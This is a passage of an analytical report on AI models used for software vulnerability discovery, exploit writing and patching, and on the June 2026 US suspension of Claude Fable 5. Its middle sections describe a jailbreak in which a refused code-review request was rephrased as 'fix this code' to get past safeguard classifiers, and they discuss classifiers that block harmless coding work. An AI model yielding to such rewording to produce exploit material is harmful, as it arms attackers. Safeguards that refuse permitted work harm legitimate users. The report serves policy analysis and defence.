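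The AI Cyber Challenge offers a rough comparison over time. To find a flaw, a team had to produce an input that triggered it, which is an early step towards an attack. DARPA reports that the share of flaws found rose 2.3-fold, from 37% in the August 2024 semifinal to 86% in the final a year later, while the share patched rose 2.7-fold, from 25% to 68%. But the tasks changed between rounds, and the final dropped a rule that a team's patch counted only if the team had also triggered the flaw. That change would have raised the patching score even if the systems hadn't improved.

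The difficulty of finding flaws limits both attackers and defenders. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find 920 real flaws, produce inputs that triggered them and patch them. The agents were good at patching, even though the grader also ran the developers' own tests, but they struggled to find and trigger the flaws. Most of the repairs were small, with a median of seven changed lines. EVMbench, which tests models on programs that handle money on a blockchain, draws on 120 flaws and has separate tasks for detection, patching and exploitation. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), EVMbench's creators also concluded that discovery was the main bottleneck.

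A new model that mainly improves discovery would therefore help both attackers and defenders, and who gained more would depend on what each side could do with the extra flaws it found. None of these tests compares successive models from one developer on both exploitation and strictly graded repair. The faster growth of exploit-building described in *The Oracle's Gambit* is still an estimate, and the measured results are too few and too mixed to confirm or reject it.

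### From a passing patch to a repaired program

All of these benchmarks stop when the grader accepts a patch. In practice, the program's maintainers also have to accept it, and they may object to its style, its effect on speed or how hard it is to maintain. Users then have to install it.

The AI Cyber Challenge came closest to this stage because its systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from the US health research agency ARPA-H, reports 18 such flaws and 11 patches. The agency says maintainers found and fixed one of the 18 at the same time. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12. These are patches the systems wrote, whether or not maintainers accepted them.

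Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that automatic repair is now cheap enough to run routinely. At the CWE-bench price, 100 attempts with Opus 5.5 would cost $185, and about 33 would fail. If an expert needs 45 minutes to check each patch, as in the test of Claude Code, finding the bad ones would mean 75 hours of checking for all 100.

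## What organisations with early access found and fixed

Checking reports also became the slow part of the work for organisations that used restricted models on live software. Their results are the most direct evidence of what other defenders went without, although the models' developers chose who took part and published most of the figures.

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a model that could find zero-days and write exploits for them on its own. It kept the model from the public and gave access to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare.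 The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* lists Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the members. Including the first partners, the programme had about 200 members, not the 150 given in that article.

The organisations with early access were unusual among defenders. Anthropic estimated that, at most of the new partners, a single major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Nearly all of them lacked access to Mythos Preview, just as they would have under an embargo.

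### What users of Mythos Preview reported

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That is an average of about 200 each. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the false-positive rate was lower than that of human testers. Anthropic's total doesn't show how many of the partners' findings had been confirmed or patched.

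Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. If that were true of a partner with 200 findings, a similar company without access would have missed about 180 of them in the first month. That figure is an upper limit, because the partners were comparing Mythos Preview with their earlier methods, which may not have included a thorough search with the best public model. A smaller company would also miss fewer bugs because it has less code to search.

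Counts of flaws leave out other benefits of access. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used another security-focused model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to build a fuzzing lab, which feeds a program malformed inputs to see what makes it fail. OpenAI reports that this took less than a day, compared with the firm's estimate of at least several weeks by hand. A lab like this keeps finding flaws after the model has built it.

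Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published the results by stage. The table covers flaws the model rated high or critical, up to 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| The model reported a flaw | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
| Somebody checked the report | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
| The flaw was genuine | 1,587 | The same checkers |
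| The flaw was genuine and high or critical | 1,094 | The same checkers |
| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 | Anthropic, partly from Claude's own severity ratings |
| The maintainers patched the flaw | 75 | Anthropic, partly from Claude's search for unannounced patches |
| Users installed the patch | Unknown | Nobody |

The 1,587 flaws from this scan were genuine, but the checkers confirmed only 1,094 of them as high or critical. Anthropic expects the scan to yield nearly 3,900 such flaws if the 4,450 unchecked reports are as accurate as the checked ones. Of the 530 reports it sent to maintainers, 175 were unchecked because some maintainers asked for the raw reports. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

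Maintainers had patched 14% of the high and critical flaws that they knew about. Anthropic says the figure is low because most reports were only weeks old, some maintainers patch without an announcement, and the projects were already overloaded. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 patches for 1,596 reports across all severities. Subtracting the high and critical flaws leaves 22 patches for 1,066 reports, or about 2%, so maintainers seem to have worked on the worst flaws first.

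Installing a patch can take much longer than this. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, and would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. The maintainers have patched the library, but the makers and owners of those devices still have to update them.

According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla employs people to repair the code, and Firefox normally updates itself, so most of these patches probably reached users fairly soon.

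Anthropic has a similar advantage with its own systems, where it is both the maintainer and the user. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues there, and that Amodei considers them representative of what AI is uncovering across the industry. If he is right, companies without such a model may have thousands of issues that they don't know about. But an "issue" could be anything from a serious vulnerability to a careless setting, and the count comes from Anthropic alone. Mathur also doesn't say which models found the issues, so a public model could have found some of them.

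### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, to a selected group of approved customers. The day before, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* had described how the company's own staff used the model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program may do. They were looking for flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine, known as root access. An attacker can use these flaws only if they can already run programs on the machine.

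Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how AI agents searched the Linux kernel for flaws. A first group of agents picked the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group searched those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated machine, and succeeded with 1,724. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only about 3% of the 584 they couldn't trigger resulted from a mistaken analysis, so some of the rest may also be real.

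The last group of agents wrote exploits and tested them on a standard installation with its usual protections. They produced 1,169 exploits that gave root access, which OpenAI traced to 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The model also drafted a patch for each. The company's researchers review every exploit and patch before they send anything to the maintainers. This review is needed because, in an early run, 20 of the 200 exploits that the agents claimed were successful used a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to test.

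The model only drafted patches for the nearly 1,000 flaws that TechRadar's title describes as patched. Ten days after the run began, the official kernel contained patches for 61 of the 948 flaws. Another 43 patches were in preparation, and people were publicly discussing 299 of the flaws.

Even the 61 fixes may have had nothing to do with OpenAI. TechRadar writes that the maintainers had already patched these flaws by the time OpenAI finished its analysis. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, which leaves 360 that somebody else knew about. This is the sum of the 61 patched flaws and the 299 under discussion, so OpenAI seems to have counted both groups as already known. If so, other people found all 61, and the run had not yet led to any patches in the official kernel. OpenAI says it has since sent hundreds of reports and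 patches, starting with the most serious flaws.

GPT-6 Cyber's results on Firefox have more outside support. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Mozilla classified all of them as high severity. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* says Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) cautions that OpenAI's announcement rests on the company's own tests, but Mozilla had to judge these reports for itself before changing Firefox.

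### How much of this needed a restricted model

Using an older and a newer model on the same software gives the best evidence of what defenders could not have found with the models they had.

| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities Mozilla found in a Firefox version | At most 27 (Claude Opus 4.6, version 148) | 271 (Mythos Preview, version 150) |
| Working exploits for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 181 (Mythos Preview) |
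| Flaws in the Linux kernel with a root exploit | 166 (GPT-5.6 Sol, July) | 948 (GPT-6 Cyber, October) |
| Cost per Linux exploit | $3,095 | $1,280 |

Some of the tenfold rise in Firefox findings may come from a bigger effort, because the figure isn't adjusted for how long Mozilla spent with each model. But Mozilla had already removed the flaws that Opus 4.6 found, which made the later search harder. The search with GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 flaws, was harder for the same reason. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, says in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) that the model found them after several generations of leading models had already helped secure the browser.

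ENTER.CO's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux* reports that the Linux run cost $513,690 in July and about $1.21 million in October. If OpenAI had spent the larger sum in July and the results had grown in proportion, GPT-5.6 Sol would have produced about 392 exploits. Each extra exploit probably gets harder to find, so the actual number would be lower. At equal cost, the newer model was probably between 2.4 and 5.7 times as productive. Bot Mutiny says OpenAI used the same research software for both models, so a change in that software can't explain the difference. OpenAI presumably also ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the blocks that stop normal customers from getting exploits, so the gap would be wider for many defenders.

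The Firefox exploit results support the case for withholding Mythos Preview. Anthropic had each model try to exploit flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. That is about a ninetyfold improvement in exploitation, compared with about a tenfold improvement in discovery. The exploitation ratio is so large partly because Opus 4.6 could hardly write exploits at all, and it counts successful attempts, not distinct flaws. It still suggests that withholding the model denied attackers limited to public models in April 2026 an ability to write exploits that they barely had, while defenders missed a smaller improvement in finding flaws, which they could already do.

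But public models could already find serious flaws. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used Claude Code to find several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could exploit remotely. He said he had never found such a flaw before. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, says the model was a version of Opus. It also says the security company AISLE used its own AI system to find flaws in OpenSSL and curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, months before Mythos Preview appeared.

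AISLE also found that smaller, older models could reproduce one of Mythos Preview's findings, a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. But the flaw was already public, so AISLE knew where to look, and recognising a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than finding that piece. OpenAI's agents examined 5,034 parts of the Linux kernel. If a small model had wrongly flagged 10% of them, it would have produced about 500 false reports. Agents that automatically try to trigger each reported flaw could remove many of these, so a cheap model with good software around it may come closer to Mythos Preview than its size suggests. AISLE sells such software and would benefit if that were true.

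The Zcash cryptocurrency case is a better test of discovery because the flaw was not yet known. A researcher using the public Claude Opus 4.8 found a serious flaw, and a later audit with Mythos found no other. If there was nothing left to find, the restricted model would have added nothing here. But this is a single case, and people hear about a public model's successes more often than about the flaws it misses. The 81 Firefox flaws suggest that the restricted model can add something.

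Other people already knew about 360 of the 948 Linux flaws, or 38%. These are also useful evidence because nobody selected them to make a point about models. Defenders without GPT-6 Cyber would have learned of them anyway, so at most 588 flaws required the restricted model to find, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have found some of those with a larger budget. The overlap also weakens Rescorla's argument for leaving flaws unreported, which depends on others being unlikely to find them. If other researchers had found more than a third of these flaws, attackers could have found some too.

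### When repair is the bottleneck

Anthropic wrote in May that progress in software security had become limited by verifying, reporting and patching vulnerabilities rather than by finding them. High and critical flaws from its open-source scan took two weeks to patch on average. Other AI tools were adding to the same maintainers' work, often with poor reports. Jaya Baloo of AISLE told Help Net Security that the maintainer of curl had announced a month's break from reviewing reports so he could go back to developing the program. ENTER.CO cites Google figures showing that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed across the industry rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

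The volunteers on a hypothetical open-source project have 80 hours a month for security. They check each report as it arrives, which takes two hours, and spend the remaining time on repairs, which take six hours each. To keep the example simple, every report is genuine.

| What the new model changes | Reports a month | Hours spent checking | Hours left for repairs | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
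| Nothing | 15 | 30 | 50 | 8 |
| Finds twice as many flaws | 30 | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Halves repair time | 15 | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| Finds twice as many and halves repair time | 30 | 60 | 20 | 7 |
| Also halves checking time | 30 | 30 | 50 | 17 |

Finding more flaws, with no other improvement, makes this project less safe, because reading the reports takes time the volunteers would otherwise spend on repairs. This is presumably why some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. If the volunteers leave the extra reports unread, they still repair 10 flaws a month, so the better model doesn't help them. Halving the time each repair takes nearly doubles the number of flaws repaired. A model that finds more flaws needs to save time on both checking and repair, for instance by supplying a working exploit and a sound patch with each report.

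With the take-up and six-week delay used earlier, each organisation loses 0.39 user-months. A project like this one would complete two or three fewer repairs if the withheld model would have halved its repair time. If the model would only have found more flaws, the project would lose no repairs and might even benefit from the delay.

The example treats all flaws as equally serious. A longer list can still help if it contains worse flaws and the volunteers can identify them and repair them first. The scan of open-source projects suggests that maintainers do repair the worst flaws first. OpenAI decided to send the most serious Linux flaws first, as the kernel's developers suggested, which saves them some sorting.

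Attackers don't have this bottleneck. Someone who finds 30 flaws instead of 15 can pick the easiest to exploit and ignore the others. For projects with a long backlog, an embargo on a model that mainly improves discovery may therefore hurt attackers more than defenders, provided the attackers have no good substitute. But Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release, and defenders lose that help too under an embargo. Checks before release are especially valuable to an overloaded project because the programmer who wrote the code can fix it immediately, without a report or an emergency update.

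Companies that repair their own software can act on findings much faster than volunteers. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. In three weeks, customers used it with the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the vulnerabilities found in the Mythos Preview scan. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who owns the code. We can learn little about the two models from this comparison, and Anthropic doesn't give the severity of the 2,100 flaws. But the customers' results do show that many companies had plenty to repair with a public model while they waited for a better one. Mozilla had more to gain from the next model because it had already repaired most of what earlier models could find in Firefox.

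The backlog may also be temporary. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, wrote on 8 November that the kernel was now getting fixes faster than new reports, which he called "lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. Many of the kernel's developers are paid for their work, so the kernel may be catching up sooner than projects that depend on one or two volunteers. As a project catches up, its maintainers can fix new flaws as they are reported, so they lose more when an AI developer withholds a model that would find the next ones.

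## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a leading coding model, to the public on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone until 1 July. Overloaded volunteers and well-staffed software companies alike lost access for those 19 days. The suspension is the closest real case to an embargo, although customers had already had the model for three days.

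Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on the same day for its Glasswing partners, and differs only in its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity. The probe passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. If the conversation is blocked, an older public model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, whereas Mythos 5 answers cyber requests itself. At launch, Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 took over in less than 5% of sessions, and admitted that it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal to release Fable 5 sooner.

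### The order and the return

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control directive covering foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, who believes officials wanted this result and used export controls as the available legal tool.

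| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Government approves access for some US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is back |

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the administration lifted the controls on 30 June and that customers regained access a day later. Some Glasswing partners may have waited longer than the public. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the remaining partners, and its brief update of 1 July doesn't mention them.

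According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the disputed technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick warnings of serious bypasses, and computing capacity for testing. Anthropic presents these as its own commitments, so it is unclear which of them the government required.

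### "Fix this code"

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way to get around a model's safeguards) that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Researchers at Amazon, which is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models, had found the jailbreak. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally took the finding to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and the National Cyber Director.

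Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones, and asked it to review the code for security issues. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code", which it did. Through several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

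Heartbleed shows why a request for a repair can end this way. The added length check shows anyone who reads the patch where the flaw was. To test the patch, the model writes a script that sends a false length and checks that the server discards the message. The same script is already most of an exploit, because an unpatched server responds to it by sending back part of its memory.

A classifier that blocks "review this code for security issues" and allows "fix this code" is therefore separating requests by little more than their wording. flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, a blog post opposing the directive, defends the distinction on the grounds that Fable 5 refused to do reconnaissance but agreed to repair code. But an attacker can also copy an open-source program and ask the model to fix it. Moussouris concludes that no one can remove this ability without making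 the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

It is easier to draw a line between demonstrating a flaw and exploiting it. For many memory flaws, a test only crashes the program, and turning that crash into control of the machine takes much more work. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. He also said that a user couldn't give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon hadn't claimed otherwise.

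Anthropic's main reply was that the technique gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and says the technique only bypassed the blocks on requests within this margin.

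Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks on four criteria, and the technique looks milder on some than on others. It adds little capability if weaker models can do the same, and the manual steps make it slower to turn into an attack. But "fix this code" is a very easy request to think of and can apply to almost any program. Anthropic's case rests mostly on the first criterion, added capability, and Anthropic ran the tests itself. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, attributes a similar finding to Amazon, which would be stronger evidence because Amazon had raised the concern.

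### The case for the directive

A broad jailbreak that removed Fable 5's safeguards would have given any customer the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's tests, which measure the Mythos models with the safeguards off, show how much an attacker limited to Opus 4.8 would have gained.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a full exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
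| Average share of exploitation steps completed on ExploitBench | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw and used it at least to write to memory | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description on CyberGym | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |

The tenfold difference in the first row overstates the danger to people using Firefox, because the test leaves out the browser's sandbox and other defences. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Mythos 5 against simulated networks and judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it was inside. Anthropic wrote at launch that models of this class could make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper.

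The safeguards had held up well, but Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. An external reward programme had produced none in over 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. On the third day after release, a company that hosts the model told officials that its researchers had got past one of the safeguards, and the officials couldn't be sure how much further someone else might get.

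An official could reasonably prefer to pause first and investigate afterwards, because the government can lift a suspension but a later patch can't bring back stolen data. Acting three days after launch also limited the disruption, since few companies could have come to depend on Fable 5 by then. The suspension gave Anthropic time to train a better classifier, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested. According to flyingpenguin, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, alleged that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. If that is true, the order may have been the only way to get a fix quickly.

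This supports a short pause on Fable 5 better than it supports the order, which also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 users already had a version with the cyber safeguards lifted, so bypassing Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Officials might have had separate worries about foreign users of Mythos 5, but Anthropic's account mentions none. The uncertainty about the jailbreak was also partly avoidable. Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass, so a basic comparison with those models seems to have taken only hours. Running it before the order would have weakened the case for acting the same evening.

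### The open letter

On 14 June, Stamos and other security leaders wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the restrictions. AI Village, a community of AI security researchers, helped draft the letter, according to its *On Fable and Export Controls*. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current and former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June.

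The signatories argued that the jailbreak enabled only secure code review, and that code review is defensive. They listed GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi 2.7 as substitutes. They also wrote that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones and that the Chinese government probably had private capabilities beyond those. The claim about private capabilities is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The signatories wanted future restrictions to rest on scientific evidence and democratic rulemaking, with transparent enforcement.

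They called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This is fair for reproducing known flaws, where Mythos 5 was less than six points ahead of Opus 4.8, but not for exploitation. Mythos 5 completed 78% of the steps on ExploitBench, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos made the narrower claim that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and did especially well at writing exploits, but that the public had only ever had Fable 5. He went too far in saying that Opus 4.8 had no protections against cyber misuse, since Anthropic directs customers who need it for dual-use security work to a verification programme.

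SC Media reports that Zack Korman, cofounder of the security startup Embroidery, thought the letter's statements contradicted each other. If other models do the same work, neither attackers nor the defenders who can use those models lose anything when Fable 5 is suspended. The statements can be consistent if some defenders can't switch, or if defenders lose something that has little to do with finding flaws, such as Fable 5's advantage in ordinary programming. Korman also noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos before the order, so lifting the order wouldn't give them access.

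Another critic, the security veteran Davi Ottenheimer, opposed the directive but accused some signatories of playing down Mythos after presenting it as a threat. Many signatories also had money at stake. Stamos is chief product officer at Corridor, an AI security startup. Others run or help run Sophos, Socket and VulnCheck, which sell security products, and one cofounded Veracode. Companies that build products on leading models lose when a model disappears without warning. But a company that sells code scanning may also compete with the model, so the signatories' interests are mixed. Moussouris, who also signed, sells help with handling vulnerabilities. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she says that Anthropic isn't paying her.

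### Encryption and secret flaws

Several opponents compared the directive with US export controls on encryption. In the early 1990s, the government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its sale abroad. Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption as a result, which made stealing data easy. The controls were aimed at foreigners but also weakened products that Americans used, just as the Fable 5 directive took the model from Americans too. The Clinton administration relaxed many of the controls later in the decade.

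Jaya Baloo of Aisle also compares restrictions on AI models with the encryption controls. The comparison fits the restrictions' side effects better than the models' danger. Encryption protects its users' data and can't break into anyone else's computer, whereas Mythos 5 can help someone do that. A closer precedent is the 2013 addition of "intrusion software" to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between governments on exports of weapons and dual-use technology. Like Mythos 5, intrusion software can serve both attackers and defenders. Moussouris helped renegotiate the rule because its broad wording put vulnerability disclosure and incident response under export controls. The negotiators kept the control but won exemptions for defensive work. A similar exemption for AI would have to define defensive use, which is hard, as "fix this code" shows.

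Baloo's other comparison is with the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which US agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw they have found or keep it secret for intelligence work. They weigh the flaw's value to them against the harm if someone else finds and uses it. Withholding a model involves a similar judgement about how likely others are to find the same flaws without it, which is the probability p in Rescorla's inequality. Anthropic's tests suggest that p was close to 1 for the flaws in the Amazon report, at least for anyone who used a current model to examine the same code.

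The process considers one known flaw at a time, while a model may find thousands that nobody has listed. A secret flaw also gives the government a means of spying, which a suspended model doesn't. The process is more useful here as an example of procedure, because agencies have written criteria and hear from officials who represent defensive as well as offensive interests. Stamos complained that Anthropic had no written standard to meet, and contrasted its position with that of an aircraft maker, which knows why regulators have grounded its plane and what it must do to fly again.

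### What users lost

The suspension made almost no difference to explicit security work. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers blocked such requests so consistently that its results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, which stayed available. On ExploitBench, the safeguards interrupted 407 of 410 attempts, though Fable 5 did some work first, since the block came after an average of 27 turns. Aikido, a security company, called it pointless to benchmark Fable 5 for cyber work.

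Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 may also have covered milder defensive work. When Hendrix asked what a hospital's security officer could no longer do without Fable 5, Stamos said the model had looked very good for automating security operations and attack detection. But *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, by the security team at the cloud company Box, cites early tests by a researcher at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which Opus 4.8 answered requests made to Fable 5 about incident response, detection and basic forensics. If his experience was typical, the hospital had little help from Fable 5 with this work even before the suspension. Box also warns that security teams would trigger the fallback far more often than the 5% average.

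The remaining loss was in general coding, along with any flaws the model fixes or avoids while doing it. Box expected that ordinary code review could find flaws without triggering the classifiers, and the Amazon report shows that simple requests for repairs got past them. Anthropic's evidence of a large coding advantage includes a report from the payments company Stripe, where Fable 5 migrated a 50-million-line program in a day. That report compared the model with a team working by hand for over two months, but users in June could have tried Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In the later benchmark by Wu and colleagues, someone with access to all five rival models would have lost secure solutions to only about 4% of the tasks without Fable 5. Some of those rivals were newer than the models available in June, so the loss at the time may have been larger.

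How much use was lost depends on how quickly customers would have adopted the model. On the gradual curve used earlier, with rivals catching up after six months, each organisation loses about 0.18 user-months, or five days of use, from a 19-day delay. Existing customers could switch to Fable 5 as easily as choosing it from a menu, so many would have lost nearly the full 19 days. Even that loss makes little difference to security if the model is only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at the work the classifiers allow.

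Small teams on subscriptions also lost some free use. Anthropic had intended to include Fable 5 in their subscriptions from 9 to 22 June, but they got only the first few days. They got another week from 1 July, when they could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, a model that actually did cyber work, but Anthropic said its other models weren't affected, which would include Mythos Preview. On the tests above, Mythos Preview scored between 0.7 and 17.6 percentage points lower than Mythos 5, with the smallest differences in finding flaws. The difference in price may have mattered more, because Mythos 5 cost less than half as much to run. Stamos told Hendrix that the security company Palo Alto Networks had spent about a million dollars running Mythos on its own code. A partner with a fixed budget could have searched less than half as much code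 with Mythos Preview as with Mythos 5.

Attackers also lost very little, as long as the safeguards worked. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks when it blocked requests without passing them to Opus 4.8. Moussouris writes that adversaries kept working with GPT-5.5 and other capable models, though she gives no data. The suspension therefore improved security only if somebody would otherwise have found and used a broad jailbreak in those 19 days, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely that was.

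### Losses after 1 July

Defenders may lose more to the new classifier than they did to the suspension. Anthropic says it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and those requests then go to Opus 4.8. It hasn't published how much more often this happens. If an extra 5% of a team's coding work went to the older model, the team would lose as much Fable 5 work in 380 days as it did in the whole suspension. At 20%, it would take 95 days. Anthropic plans to reduce these errors, but the loss has no fixed end. It also affects bug fixing, which Moussouris calls the most valuable thing a model can do for defence.

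Customers also learned that they can lose access to a model overnight. Stamos told Hendrix that a sudden loss of Opus 4.8, which companies had built into their systems, would have caused severe outages around the world because most had no tested backup. He cited the security engineer Niels Provos, who expects companies to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Preparing one takes time and money, but it would reduce the disruption from the next withdrawal. That withdrawal would also provide less protection, since an attacker can download the same model.

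Axios quotes Stamos as saying the directive set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. Moussouris sees it putting pressure on every US developer to adopt oversensitive safeguards. These are predictions by people who opposed the order, and its effect would be hard to distinguish from caution that developers adopted for their own reasons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig expects AI developers to consider controls that check users' nationality. With such checks, a similar order could leave American defenders with access but cut off foreign hospitals and software maintainers, including maintainers whose code Americans use.

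### What a study would need to compare

Anthropic, Stamos and Moussouris argued about the suspension but gave no figures for its effect on patching, code output, outages or attacks. An editor at SANS asked what the pause had accomplished and suggested that it was mainly good publicity for Anthropic.

Researchers could answer part of the question without data from June by giving the same coding and repair tasks to Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Fable 5 with its original classifier and Fable 5 with the new one, then running hidden tests for function and security. The difference between Fable 5 and the best substitute would show what each day of use was worth, and the difference between the two classifiers would show the lasting loss from the settlement. The test would need about 4,000 tasks per version to reliably detect an increase in successful repairs from 65% to 68%.

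Measuring the effect on real software is harder. A study could compare teams that used Fable 5 heavily in its first three days with similar teams that stayed on other models, and follow both groups until August. It would record how long each team took to install a patch after a flaw was reported, and how many flaws reviewers later found in code written during the suspension. The comparison group is essential because 9 June was also the day of Microsoft's monthly security updates, when many administrators install patches anyway. If Fable 5 made a difference, its users' lead over the other group should shrink after 12 June and grow again after 1 July, though by less if the new classifier interferes with their work.

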